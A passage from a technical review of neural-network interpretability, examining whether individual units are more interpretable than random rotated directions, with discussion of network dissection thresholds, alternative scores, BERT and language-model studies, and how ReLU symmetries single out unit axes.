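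Zhou and colleagues also varied the activation threshold, from the top 0.25% to the top 4%, for the unrotated conv5 units of the Places205 network. Tighter thresholds resulted in fewer detected objects, and at looser ones more units matched colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit detected paintings and another horses at the usual 0.5%, but at looser thresholds both best matched "brown".

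They do not report the same test on rotated units, where the choice of threshold could matter more. By the formula above, a mask can cover at most 5 concepts of 1% each and still pass at the tightest of these thresholds, or 20 at the loosest. A looser threshold should therefore let more mixtures pass, though many might match a generic label such as "brown" and add few unique detectors.

The cut-off may also be too low. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) point out that a network could achieve a perfect score, with every channel counted as a detector, even if each barely exceeded 0.04. They argue that this gives a false sense of security.

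A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector, because outlining an object pixel by pixel on a coarse grid is much harder than detecting that it is present. A later study by Bau and others, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), keeps the 4% cut-off and describes a unit in a scene classifier that has an IoU of only 9.0% with airplanes. A threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

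Another defence of the 0.04 cut-off is that only comparisons between networks matter. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies it to chest X-rays for this reason, while acknowledging that the threshold changes the number of detectors. This is reasonable if the networks have similar distributions of IoU values. In the rotation experiment, however, the rotated units are all mixtures, and their IoU values may cluster just below 0.04 or far below it. The published counts do not distinguish these cases, so they are better evidence for the direction of the difference in interpretability than for its size.

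### Scores without a cut-off

Losch and colleagues proposed the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), which fixes neither the activation threshold nor the cut-off. They argue that the 0.5% rule fails for some distributions of activations. For instance, some of their networks have channels that output only 0 or 1. In one such layer, network dissection with its default settings matched 4 of 25 channels to a concept, while their method matched 20. The rule has a similar problem with reversed units, because many pixels share the highest value.

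They also found that the IoU favours large concepts. They trained one channel to detect hair, but its best matches under IoU were "torso" and "painted". Painted surfaces cover 1,087.5 pixels per image on average and hair only 93.8. AUiC therefore uses a balanced measure,

mIoU = ½ [IoU(mask, concept) + IoU(outside the mask, outside the concept)].

Under this measure, the hair channel's best matches were "person" (0.57) and "hair" (0.55). For each channel and concept, the method tries different activation thresholds and keeps the one with the highest mIoU. It then assigns each channel its best concept. If N(ξ) is the number of channels whose best mIoU is at least ξ, and K is the number of all channels, then

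AUiC = (2/K) ∫ N(ξ) dξ, with ξ running from 0.5 to 1.

A channel whose best mIoU is m contributes 2m − 1 to the integral if m is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. AUiC is the average contribution, so it ranges from 0 for no alignment to 1 for perfect alignment.

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, adapted the idea to compare whole bases. Their two scores use the ordinary IoU and integrate over every cut-off from 0 to 1:

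S1 = ∫ (number of units with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

S2 = ∫ (number of different concepts with a unit of IoU ≥ ξ) dξ.

S1 is therefore the sum of the units' IoU values, and S2 is the sum of the best IoU for each assigned concept. If two lamp units have IoU values of 0.20 and 0.10 and a grass unit has 0.06, S1 is 0.36 and S2 is 0.26. S2 corresponds to the count of unique detectors, while S1 and AUiC include every unit. Of the three, only AUiC divides by the number of units.

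Doumanoglou and colleagues choose each unit's label on one part of Broden and calculate its IoU on another. This matters because the best match among hundreds of concepts often scores well partly by luck, which may have lifted some random mixtures over the cut-off in the original method. However, they keep the top-0.5% threshold for the original units, so S1 and S2 remove one of the two thresholds and AUiC removes both.

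The idealised masks show how the scores differ. Each mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and is divided evenly among k concepts of 1% each. (AUiC would also adjust the mask, which stays fixed here.)

| Concepts in the mask (k) | Contribution to S1 (the IoU) | Detector at 0.04? | Contribution to AUiC, before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | yes | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.200 | yes | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.091 | yes | 0.078 |
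| 8 | 0.043 | yes | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.038 | no | 0.025 |

The count gives a one-concept unit and an eight-concept mixture the same score, but gives a nine-concept mixture a lower one. S1 and AUiC decline smoothly as the mask spreads over more concepts, with most of the loss between one concept and two. A weakness of these smooth scores is that weak matches add up. In S1, 256 units with an IoU of 0.02 contribute slightly more than ten units with an IoU of 0.5, although the weak matches may be little better than chance.

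Correlation also avoids thresholds, by comparing a unit's activations directly with the presence of a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues found it the most reliable metric for units whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 means every correct label scores higher than every wrong one, correlation averaged 0.88 and the IoU 0.81. The researchers suggest that converting activations to a mask discards information, and that no single threshold suits all units.

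Correlation also shows when mixing must lower a score. Suppose that a layer's 256 units vary equally and independently, and that only unit 17 correlates with lamps, with correlation ρ. A rotated unit with weight w on unit 17 then has a correlation of wρ, and the best of the 256 rotated units reaches only about 0.18ρ. The best match for lamps therefore drops by over 80%, with no threshold or cut-off involved. Now suppose instead that each original unit has a correlation of ρ/16, so the layer contains the same information about lamps but no unit specialises in them. The best rotated unit again reaches about 0.18ρ, which is nearly three times the correlation of any original unit. Mixing therefore lowers the best match for a concept when the original units concentrate the concept more than random directions do, and raises the best match when they spread the concept evenly.

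## Whether the gap appears under other measures of interpretability

If the 80% drop came only from how network dissection scores masks, units and random directions should score similarly on other measures of interpretability. Researchers have compared the two by looking at the images that activate them most, by generating images for them, and by asking people or language models to describe them. The results disagree, partly because some comparisons use only the strongest activations and partly because some of the layers have no activation function.

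### Looking at the top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran the comparison that gave rise to the any-direction hypothesis. They used AlexNet and a smaller network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If φ(x) is the vector of activations that an image x produces in a layer, the top image for unit i is

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩.

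Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum, and argmax picks the image with the largest result from a set that the network did not see in training. Replacing eᵢ with a random vector v gives the top image for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues checked by eye whether the few highest-ranking images for each unit or direction had something in common. The images for random directions seemed as closely related as those for units, so the researchers concluded that the unit basis is no better than a random one for studying a layer.

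They used no independent raters and published no counts. If, say, 90% of units and 60% of random directions were interpretable, the difference would be easy to miss in a few rows of pictures.

The larger problem is that top images can look consistent for almost any direction. Networks tend to place similar images close together, so a layer's activations form clusters. Some cluster lies furthest along any given direction, and its images fill the top of the ranking.

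Suppose there are 50,000 images in 1,000 clusters of 50. The top nine images for a random direction can all come from one cluster, such as white flowers, making the direction look like a flower detector. Network dissection uses the top 0.5%, which here is 250 images from at least five clusters. For a unit that detects dogs, these might be five breeds. For a random direction, they might be flowers, buses, keyboards, owls and bridges, which happen to lie equally far along it. The difference between the unit and the random direction therefore shows up in the top 250 images but not in the top nine.

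Top images also don't show which examples of a concept a direction misses. A direction that responds to a tenth of all flowers can have the same top nine images as one that responds to every flower. The rotated unit in the 2018 experiment that looked like a head detector but had a low IoU may be an example. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis does not explain how a layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

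### Generating images for a direction

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and others, examines directions in a second way. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit or direction more active. The resulting picture can separate what causes the activation from what only appears alongside it in photographs. The network was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), whose convolutional layers use ReLUs.

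Olah and his co-authors found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. They regard this as broadly consistent with the findings of both Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues. Those findings are compatible because interpretability can be common among random directions and even more common among units.

This evidence for a gap does not rely on IoU, human-drawn outlines or a list of concepts. It is weak, though, because the article describes the researchers' experience without giving rates, and they chose the random directions in its illustrations because they were interpretable.

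Generated images may also hide that a unit or direction mixes concepts, because each run of the method usually produces a single, extreme example. When the researchers generated several images at once and added a term that rewards differences among them, one GoogLeNet unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. A random direction that mixes several concepts could similarly produce one coherent image, showing only the concept that raises the activation most easily. If so, the true gap between units and random directions would be larger than it appears from single images.

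### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A stricter test is whether people can use a unit's top images to predict how it will respond to new ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such a test on 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it. They then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

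Thirty people judged each unit, and the study recorded more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as the reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time on the easiest version of the task, in which the two test images came from the extremes of the unit's range. This figure varied little between networks. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used test images with more moderate activations. Top images therefore make people seem to understand even ordinary units better than they do.

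The study sampled only units, so it cannot show a gap between units and random directions. Its design would suit that comparison, since the task needs only one number per image, which any direction gives. The comparison would also show whether the ReLU matters, because many of the sampled units are outputs of convolution or normalisation layers, which usually come before the activation function.

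Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the human participants with a program. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that most activate a direction. They mostly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network. A model based on LPIPS matched people's answers on the two-choice task moderately well for early layers, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Klindt and colleagues therefore concentrated on an early block of a ResNet50, a deeper image network, trained on small photographs in ten classes. The block has 256 output units and ends with a ReLU.

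They compared the units with directions found by several learning methods, some of which scored higher than the units, but not with random directions. The closest they came to a random mixture was a sum of two units. They rescaled each unit's activations to the same mean and spread, added them, and calculated

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)],

where II is the interpretability index. For the rescaled activations, a + b ranks images exactly as a 45-degree rotation of the two axes would. Most pairs had a negative synergy, meaning that the sum scored below the better of the two units, although a good fraction of sums scored higher than both.

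This is weaker evidence that mixing units lowers their interpretability than it first appears, because the formula compares the sum with the better of the two units. If sums and units had the same distribution of scores and the three scores were independent, the sum would score highest only one time in three, so two thirds of the synergies would be negative even without a gap. Klindt and colleagues also found that the most interpretable units gained least from being paired, and suggest that pairing dilutes them. The formula produces some of this pattern automatically, because it subtracts the unit's own high score. Comparing the sum with the average of the two units would be a fairer test.

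In another experiment, they mixed learned directions instead of units. They took the centres of clusters in the layer's activations, moved in steps from one centre to another, and scored each intermediate point by the images closest to it. The index was high at both centres and much lower between them. A mixture can therefore score badly even when neither of the directions mixed is a unit and the measure doesn't use IoU. This supports the general point that mixing lowers a score when the starting directions already match the images well.

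Two vision studies from 2026 have better measures, but use them for other comparisons. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people could predict where in a new image a feature would be active and, separately, whether they could describe the feature. The first task is close to a human version of network dissection, which also depends on location. The two tasks ranked six vision transformers similarly, based on 13,400 responses from 377 participants. This suggests that measures based on location and on description can agree, at least about whole networks. But the features were learned combinations, not single units or random directions.

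Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, used an automated score to rate units in four networks trained on photographs, including VG​G-19 and ResNet-50. (This is Junze Zhou, not the Bolei Zhou of the rotation experiments.) To find out whether highly rated units also have close counterparts in other networks, they compared units with one another. A program can score a thousand random directions as easily as a thousand units, so an automated score would allow a much larger comparison of the two than people could carry out.

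### Patterns in BERT's top sentences

The clearest published null result comes from a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT's final layer, which represents a sentence by a vector of 768 numbers. They passed 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They then picked coordinates and random directions and found the ten sentences in one collection that scored highest on each. Two annotators looked for a pattern shared by each set of ten, such as a topic or a type of phrase. As a control, the annotators also judged random sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random.

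| | Coordinates (25 sets) | Random directions (33 sets) | Random sentences (29 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Only one did | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Neither did | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Average number of sentences in a pattern | 6.80 | 6.89 | 5.05 |

The results for coordinates and random directions are almost the same, and both are far above the control. The sample is small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A rough calculation from the counts, 20 of 25 and 27 of 33, gives a difference of 2 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. The data are therefore consistent with a modest advantage for coordinates, but not with anything like an 80% drop, which would have left patterns in only 16% of the sets for random directions.

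Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed that many of these patterns were misleading. For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one Wikipedia collection described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. An annotator who saw only one collection would have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the coordinate.

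"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to annotators finding patterns too readily and partly to the geometry of the layer. The four collections of sentences occupy different regions of the layer's space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, which is the same cluster effect that weakens the test by Szegedy and colleagues. The pattern annotators see comes from the cluster furthest along the direction and need not continue along the rest of it.

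The BERT result is compatible with the AlexNet result. BERT's final vector is a running total of what the earlier layers have added, which is then normalised, and no ReLU or similar function acts on its coordinates one at a time. If the alignment in the special-basis hypothesis depends on such a function, BERT's final layer should not be expected to show that alignment. The experiment also relied on ten top sentences, which may not reveal a gap even where there is one. Separating these possibilities would require using the same measure on a layer with an activation function.

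### Automated explanations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure that uses more of the data. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terms". Another model receives only the explanation and predicts the unit's activation at each token (a word or word fragment) in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so to score well an explanation must account for weak activations as well as strong ones.

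Scores for units are usually low. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that units in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised for high scores averaged 0.718. The optimisation started from random directions, so high-scoring directions do not have to lie along the unit axes. But because these directions were optimised, their average doesn't show what a typical random direction would score.

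Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models, and included random directions among their baselines. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running totals that pass information between layers. They replaced negative values with zero before scoring both coordinates and random directions, which removes the difference in sign that complicates the AlexNet test. They did not find the coordinates any more interpretable than random directions.

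An earlier write-up from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports a different result for layer 2 of the smallest Pythia model tested, where the coordinates of the residual stream scored well above random directions. The score combined five passages with high average activation and five random ones. According to the write-up, this was misleading because some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, for example in text full of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values" then predicts which passages have high activations, but not which tokens within them do.

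An explanation can score well just by distinguishing active passages from random ones. Suppose a coordinate averages 8 in the five active passages and 0 in the five random ones, and varies within each passage with a standard deviation of 2. If an explanation leads the second model to predict 8 throughout the active passages and 0 throughout the random ones, the predictions have a correlation of 4/√(4² + 2²) = 0.89 with the actual values. Yet the explanation accounts for none of the variation within a passage, and the correlation would drop to zero if the score used only one type of passage.

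The gap on the combined score may still reflect a real property of the axes. Random directions had the same chance to stay high across whole passages, but they did so less than the coordinates. This could be related to the extreme values that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in some coordinates. If so, the coordinates differ statistically from random directions but do not match the meanings of individual tokens any better.

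The project also examined an MLP layer, the part of a language model that applies an activation function to each unit separately. Learned features scored higher there than both units and random directions. One control applied a negative offset and a ReLU to the random directions so that only their stronger values counted, but this did not noticeably raise their combined scores. Removing a random direction's weak activations is therefore not enough to make it interpretable, presumably because its strong activations also come from many sources.

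Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that rare, strong activations are easier to interpret. The interpretability scores of their learned features correlated weakly (0.15 to 0.24) with skewness and kurtosis, two measures of how often extreme values occur. Because the correlations are weak, the bell-shaped activations of a random mixture are unlikely to fully explain its low score.

Automated scores can also miss large differences. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar average scores for features learned from trained language models and features learned from models with random weights. If a score barely separates a trained model from a random one, the lack of a gap in that score between coordinates and random directions is weak evidence that they are equally meaningful.

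### How much of the 80% drop other measures confirm

The comparisons that include random directions differ in both measure and layer:

| Study | Who or what judges | Layer | Activation function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | the researchers, from top images | high layers of a digit network and AlexNet | ReLU in AlexNet | no visible difference |
| *Feature Visualization* | the researchers, from top and generated images | GoogLeNet | ReLU | random directions interpretable less often |
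| Bolukbasi and colleagues | two annotators, from ten top sentences | final layer of BERT | none | 80% of coordinates, 82% of random directions |
| *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* | language models, from top and random passages | Pythia residual stream, layer 2 | none | coordinates clearly higher |
| Cunningham and colleagues | language models, from top and random passages | Pythia residual stream | none | coordinates no higher |

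*Feature Visualization* reports that in image networks with ReLUs, units look meaningful more often than random mixtures, which supports the direction of the 2017 result. This comparison did not use IoU, so the gap is probably not just a product of that score. The comparison by Szegedy and colleagues does not overturn this, because top images can look consistent for both units and random mixtures. The three language-model results come from layers where the coordinates have no activation function of their own, so they are a poor guide to conv5.

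None of these studies confirms the size of the drop, and adding raters would not have changed that. Their raters judged directions one at a time, whereas the 80% drop is in the number of different concepts in a whole layer. If the top images for each of the 256 rotated units were consistent but the units covered only 12 concepts in total, raters would still call every unit interpretable. Random directions could therefore usually look meaningful, as Szegedy and colleagues claim, even if a random basis covers far fewer concepts, as Bau and colleagues report.

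A direct test would give people the two-choice task for the 256 conv5 units and for 256 rotated units, with test images from the whole range of activations. Raters would also describe each unit they could predict, rotated or not. Other raters, not told which descriptions came from rotated units, would then group descriptions with the same meaning. Comparing accuracy would show whether individual rotated units are harder to understand, and comparing the number of groups would show whether a random basis loses concepts when people, rather than the Broden labels, define them.

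## How the activation function singles out the unit axes

One explanation for the gap between units and random mixtures is that the activation function makes the unit axes special. The next layer can undo any rotation of a purely linear layer, but it can undo almost no such change of basis when the layer has a ReLU. The few exceptions keep the same set of unit axes.

### Changes of basis that pass through a ReLU

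Take two units whose weighted sums, before the ReLU, are 3 and −1, and turn the axes by 45 degrees as in the earlier example. If the ReLU comes first, it gives (3, 0), which the rotation turns into (2.12, −2.12). If the rotation comes first, it gives (1.41, −2.83), and the ReLU changes this to (1.41, 0).

The position of the axes determines which information the ReLU discards, so a later layer cannot always undo the effect of rotating first. The sums (3, 1) and (4, 0) pass through the ReLU unchanged and remain distinct. If the rotation comes first, they become (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, −2.83), and the ReLU turns both into (2.83, 0). The rotated layer also keeps some distinctions that the original discards. The ReLU maps both (3, −1) and (3, −2) to (3, 0), but if they are rotated first, it maps them to (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0).

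Some changes to the units give the same result whether they are applied before or after the ReLU. Swapping the two units turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), which the ReLU maps to (0, 3), and swapping them after the ReLU also gives (0, 3). Doubling the first unit gives (6, 0) either way. Reversing the first unit's sign gives different results, (0, 0) if done before the ReLU and (−3, 0) if done after.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes pass through several activation functions. For an activation function σ, they define the *intertwiner group* as the set of all invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

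σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

Suppose that applying an invertible matrix A before the activation function has the same effect as applying another invertible matrix B after it. The next layer can then cancel the change by including the inverse of B in its weights. For the ReLU, the only matrices A with this property are those that reorder the units and rescale each one by a positive factor.

A short argument rules out every other matrix. If z has no positive entries, the right-hand side is zero, so Az cannot have positive entries either. This forces every entry of A to be zero or positive. Suppose one row of A has two positive entries, a and b. Let z be 1 in the position of a, −t in the position of b, and 0 elsewhere. The row gives a − tb, so after the ReLU the left-hand side falls from a to zero as t grows. On the right-hand side, the ReLU replaces −t with zero, so the result is a for every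 positive t. The two sides disagree, so each row of A can have at most one positive entry. Because A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and no two rows have it in the same column.

Other activation functions let through different changes:

| Activation function | Changes of basis that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix, including every rotation |
| ReLU | reordering, positive rescaling |
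| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a fixed slope other than 1 | the same as ReLU |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | reordering only |
| Bell curve | reordering, reversing signs |
| Power, xᵈ | reordering, rescaling by any number except zero |

A rotation preserves lengths, so the only rotations in the ReLU's symmetry group are those that reorder the units. A random rotation Q has zero probability of being one of them.

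Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU's group consists of exactly those linear transformations that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. A unit's positive half-axis is the set of points where that unit is positive and all others are zero. Conversely, if every transformation in the group maps some finite set of half-lines onto itself, each half-line must lie along a unit axis, in the positive or negative direction. The diagonal through (1, 1), for instance, cannot belong to such a set, because rescaling the first unit moves it to (2, 1), (3, 1) and infinitely many other directions. The ReLU's symmetries alone therefore determine the unit axes.

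The changes in this group also do not change the network dissection score, which is the number of unique detectors. Reordering the units does not affect which concepts have a detector, and a positive rescaling multiplies a unit's activations and its threshold by the same number, so the mask stays the same. In a layer without an activation function, the score depends on the choice of basis, even though that choice does not affect the network's output.

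### What the symmetry leaves open

Some changes outside the intertwiner group also preserve a network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such changes in networks with one hidden layer. For example, one can copy a unit and divide its outgoing weight between the two copies, or add a group of units whose contributions cancel. Adding a lamp detector with an outgoing weight of zero would thus raise the count of unique detectors without affecting the output.

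Some changes can even reverse units without adding any. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, three units whose weighted sums always add up to zero satisfy

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) = ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(−z₂) + ReLU(−z₃).

If the next layer adds the three units, flipping the sign of all three before the ReLU doesn't change the sum, even though each unit then responds to the opposite of what it responded to before.

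Theiss and colleagues studied small ReLU networks trained on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They compared networks by the table of similarities between a layer's responses to each pair of inputs, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Networks with more units than the task needs could compute exactly the same function and have almost uncorrelated tables, so they differed by more than a rotation. The ReLU rules out arbitrary rotations, but the function a network computes does not determine which units it has.

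The symmetry is also all or nothing, and so does not measure how strongly an activation function favours its axes. A leaky ReLU with slope s can be written as

leaky(z) = sz + (1 − s) ReLU(z).

A rotation commutes with the first term, so the difference between rotating before the activation function and rotating after it is 1 − s times the difference for an ordinary ReLU. In the example with sums of 3 and −1, the two results are 2.24 apart for the ReLU and 0.22 apart for a slope of 0.9. Both functions have the same intertwiner group, although the one with slope 0.9 is nearly linear.

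If the activation function causes the gap between units and mixtures, the gap should shrink as the slope approaches 1. However, a change in the gap at the steepest slopes might only reflect a network that had learned less. Godfrey and colleagues, for a different test, trained small ResNets with a range of slopes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was about 89% for slopes up to 0.1 and 86.6% at 0.5, but fell to 73.0% at 0.9 and 41.8% at 1.

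The symmetry argument alone does not link the unit axes to concepts. Making that link requires either evidence from trained networks or a theory of learning, such as one in which training penalizes activity.

### Rotating before the ReLU

Bau and colleagues rotated activations after the ReLU, which does not have to reduce the network's accuracy. Rotating the weighted sums before the ReLU changes the function the network computes, and two experiments measured the effect on accuracy.

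Godfrey and colleagues used a Myrtle CNN, a simple five-layer convolutional network, which reached about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a matrix, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the later layers for as long as the original training had lasted. The matrix was either a random rotation or a random member of the ReLU's group, which reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors. Across ten trials at each layer, accuracy fell significantly less with the reorderings and rescalings, which the next layer can cancel exactly, than with the rotations.

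Brown and colleagues took a Myrtle CNN with 92% accuracy, rotated the weighted sums of its first layer, froze that layer, and retrained all the others. Then they rotated the second layer, froze the first two, and retrained the rest, and so on through the network. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, and the error grew with each layer. It was about as high as in a network whose early layers kept random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error significantly, again more so in later layers.

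The comparison with random weights is striking because a rotation preserves much of what a layer has learned. If W contains the layer's weights and O is the rotation, then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW,

so the rotated layer amplifies or suppresses each input pattern exactly as much as before. The rotation changes only how the ReLU divides up the result, by setting to zero the negative values of mixtures instead of those of the original units. The loss of accuracy suggests that much of what training achieves in a layer depends on where those divisions fall.

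The results show that a trained layer's weights fit the axes along which its ReLU acts, and that later layers cannot make up for a mismatch. They do not show that a network needs any particular set of axes, because both experiments froze the rotated layer. If its weights could change, they could become O⁻¹W, which would cancel the rotation before the ReLU acts and restore the original network. Many sets of units may work equally well, and Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not converge to the same one.

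Neither experiment used human labels, so testing whether the axes correspond to concepts requires scoring the original and rotated units in networks with and without the activation function.

### Rotating networks without a ReLU

Godfrey and colleagues made this comparison by repeating Bau and colleagues' 2017 rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. They generated the rotations the same way and used the same IoU cut-off.

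The first network was a standard ResNet-50. It consists of blocks that add their outputs to a running total, much like the residual stream of a language model, and a ReLU acts on the total after each addition. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without this ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with no activation function after the additions. The second and third networks still have activation functions inside their blocks.

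Without a ReLU on the total, later blocks can cancel a rotation as long as the same rotation applies at every addition. The symmetry argument therefore gives the units of the total no special role in these two networks. Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of units that are concept detectors and found:

| Network and layer | ReLU on the rotated values? | Share of detectors as the rotation grows |
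|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, final total | yes | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50, final total | no | stays level |
| ConvNeXt, final total | no | rises |
| Both ResNet-50s, a convolution inside a block | not yet | tends to rise |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the ReLU contributes to the gap, because those networks have the same architecture apart from the ReLU on the total. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used pretrained weights for the standard network but trained the modified one themselves, with their own settings. They also tested only one network of each kind. The modified network classified 76.1% of images correctly, roughly the usual figure for a ResNet-50, so removing the ReLU did not prevent it from learning the task.

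A more serious difficulty is that the two networks without a ReLU on the total had far fewer detectors even before rotation, which left less room for a drop. Suppose rotation lowers a typical unit's best IoU from 0.03 to 0.015. The IoU is below the cut-off before and after, so the share of detectors does not change, even though the original units matched concepts better than the mixtures did. A score without a cut-off, such as the sum of IoU values, would show the change. Godfrey and colleagues plot only the numbers of detectors and concepts, so their results do not rule out a similar hidden drop in the modified ResNet-50.

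The low starting point is also expected if the ReLU aligns units with concepts, since units without that alignment should do no better than random mixtures. The modified network's units should then score about as well as the standard network's fully rotated units. If they scored much lower, removing the ReLU would have done more than remove the alignment, perhaps leaving fewer concepts in the layer as a whole.

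The share of detectors rose in the last two rows. A low starting share cannot explain why it didn't fall, because roughly 30% to 60% of units inside the ResNet blocks were detectors.

### A convolution whose ReLU comes later

The result inside the blocks complicates the symmetry argument. The charts label the layer *layer4.1.conv2*, which in PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 is the raw output of a convolution. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts each unit separately, and a ReLU follows. Both operations act on the same axes that Godfrey and colleagues rotated. If treating the unit axes differently were enough to make units more interpretable, units should have scored higher than mixtures here too.

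The ReLU has not yet been applied to the values in the raw output. Applying it can hardly change the scores of the original units, because it keeps positive values in the same order. A unit's top 0.5% of locations are therefore the same before and after the ReLU, provided that the threshold is positive and the normalisation does not reverse the unit's sign. The scores of the mixtures, however, can change a great deal.

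Before the ReLU, a mixture also includes the units' negative values. If grass drives dozens of units far below zero, a mixture with negative weights on those units will be high for grass. The ReLU sets all of these units to zero, so they no longer contribute to the mixture's response to grass. The ReLU may therefore widen the gap by making mixtures worse at matching concepts, even if no unit gets better at it.

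Rotating one layer of a trained network just before its ReLU and, separately, just after it would test this. The unrotated scores should be nearly the same at both points, so any difference in the drop would have to come from the mixtures. Both measurements would also use the same weights, whereas the modified ResNet-50 learned different ones. If the count fell only after the ReLU, part of the 80% drop in AlexNet would be due to what the ReLU removes from the mixtures, and would be weaker evidence about how training arranges concepts.

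### ConvNeXt and the influence of the optimiser

The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to interpret, because ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet-50 in much more than the missing ReLU. It has larger filters, different normalisation and a smoother activation function inside its blocks. Its standard training recipe also uses a variant of Adam, while Godfrey and colleagues trained their modified ResNet-50 using gradient descent with momentum.

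The choice of optimiser matters because Adam may cause the extreme coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suspected this, and they ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* follows up by reproducing the extreme coordinates in a model with only 12 million parameters, small enough to train in under 15 minutes, and comparing Adam with ordinary gradient descent. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well after their weight space is randomly rotated.

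Special coordinates of this kind could raise the share of detectors under rotation. If a few very strong channels in ConvNeXt dominate many random mixtures, as the strong lamp unit did in the earlier example, dozens of mixtures could detect the same concept as a single channel. Whether this happens in ConvNeXt is an open question, but because it could, the rising curve doesn't necessarily show that mixtures cover more concepts than units do.

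Evidence from language models fits the symmetry argument better. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. We would expect this if nothing in the architecture fixes the stream's basis.

### Moving the axes of the activation function

Removing an activation function changes what a network can learn, which makes the results hard to compare. Bird kept the activation function in the Spotlight Resonance experiments and moved its axes instead. The usual version of tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, acts on each unit separately. Bird applied it along other directions b₁, …, bₙ at right angles to one another:

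σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ.

If the activation function causes activations to gather around the unit axes, they should gather around the function's new axes in this version. Otherwise, they should still gather around the unit axes.

The networks were small autoencoders, trained to compress images of handwritten digits or small photographs into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct them. To remove other possible sources of special axes, Bird used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam and started from random weights drawn from a normal distribution. Autoencoders also lack the one output axis per class that a classifier would have. The simplest networks had no activation function before the compressed layer, so the function could not have pushed the values towards its axes directly. Any clustering in those networks had to come from the trained weights.

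To look for clusters, Bird's method picks two of the axes and turns a direction through the plane between them, like the beam of a spotlight. At each angle θ it records the share of activation vectors that point nearly the same way as the beam b(θ):

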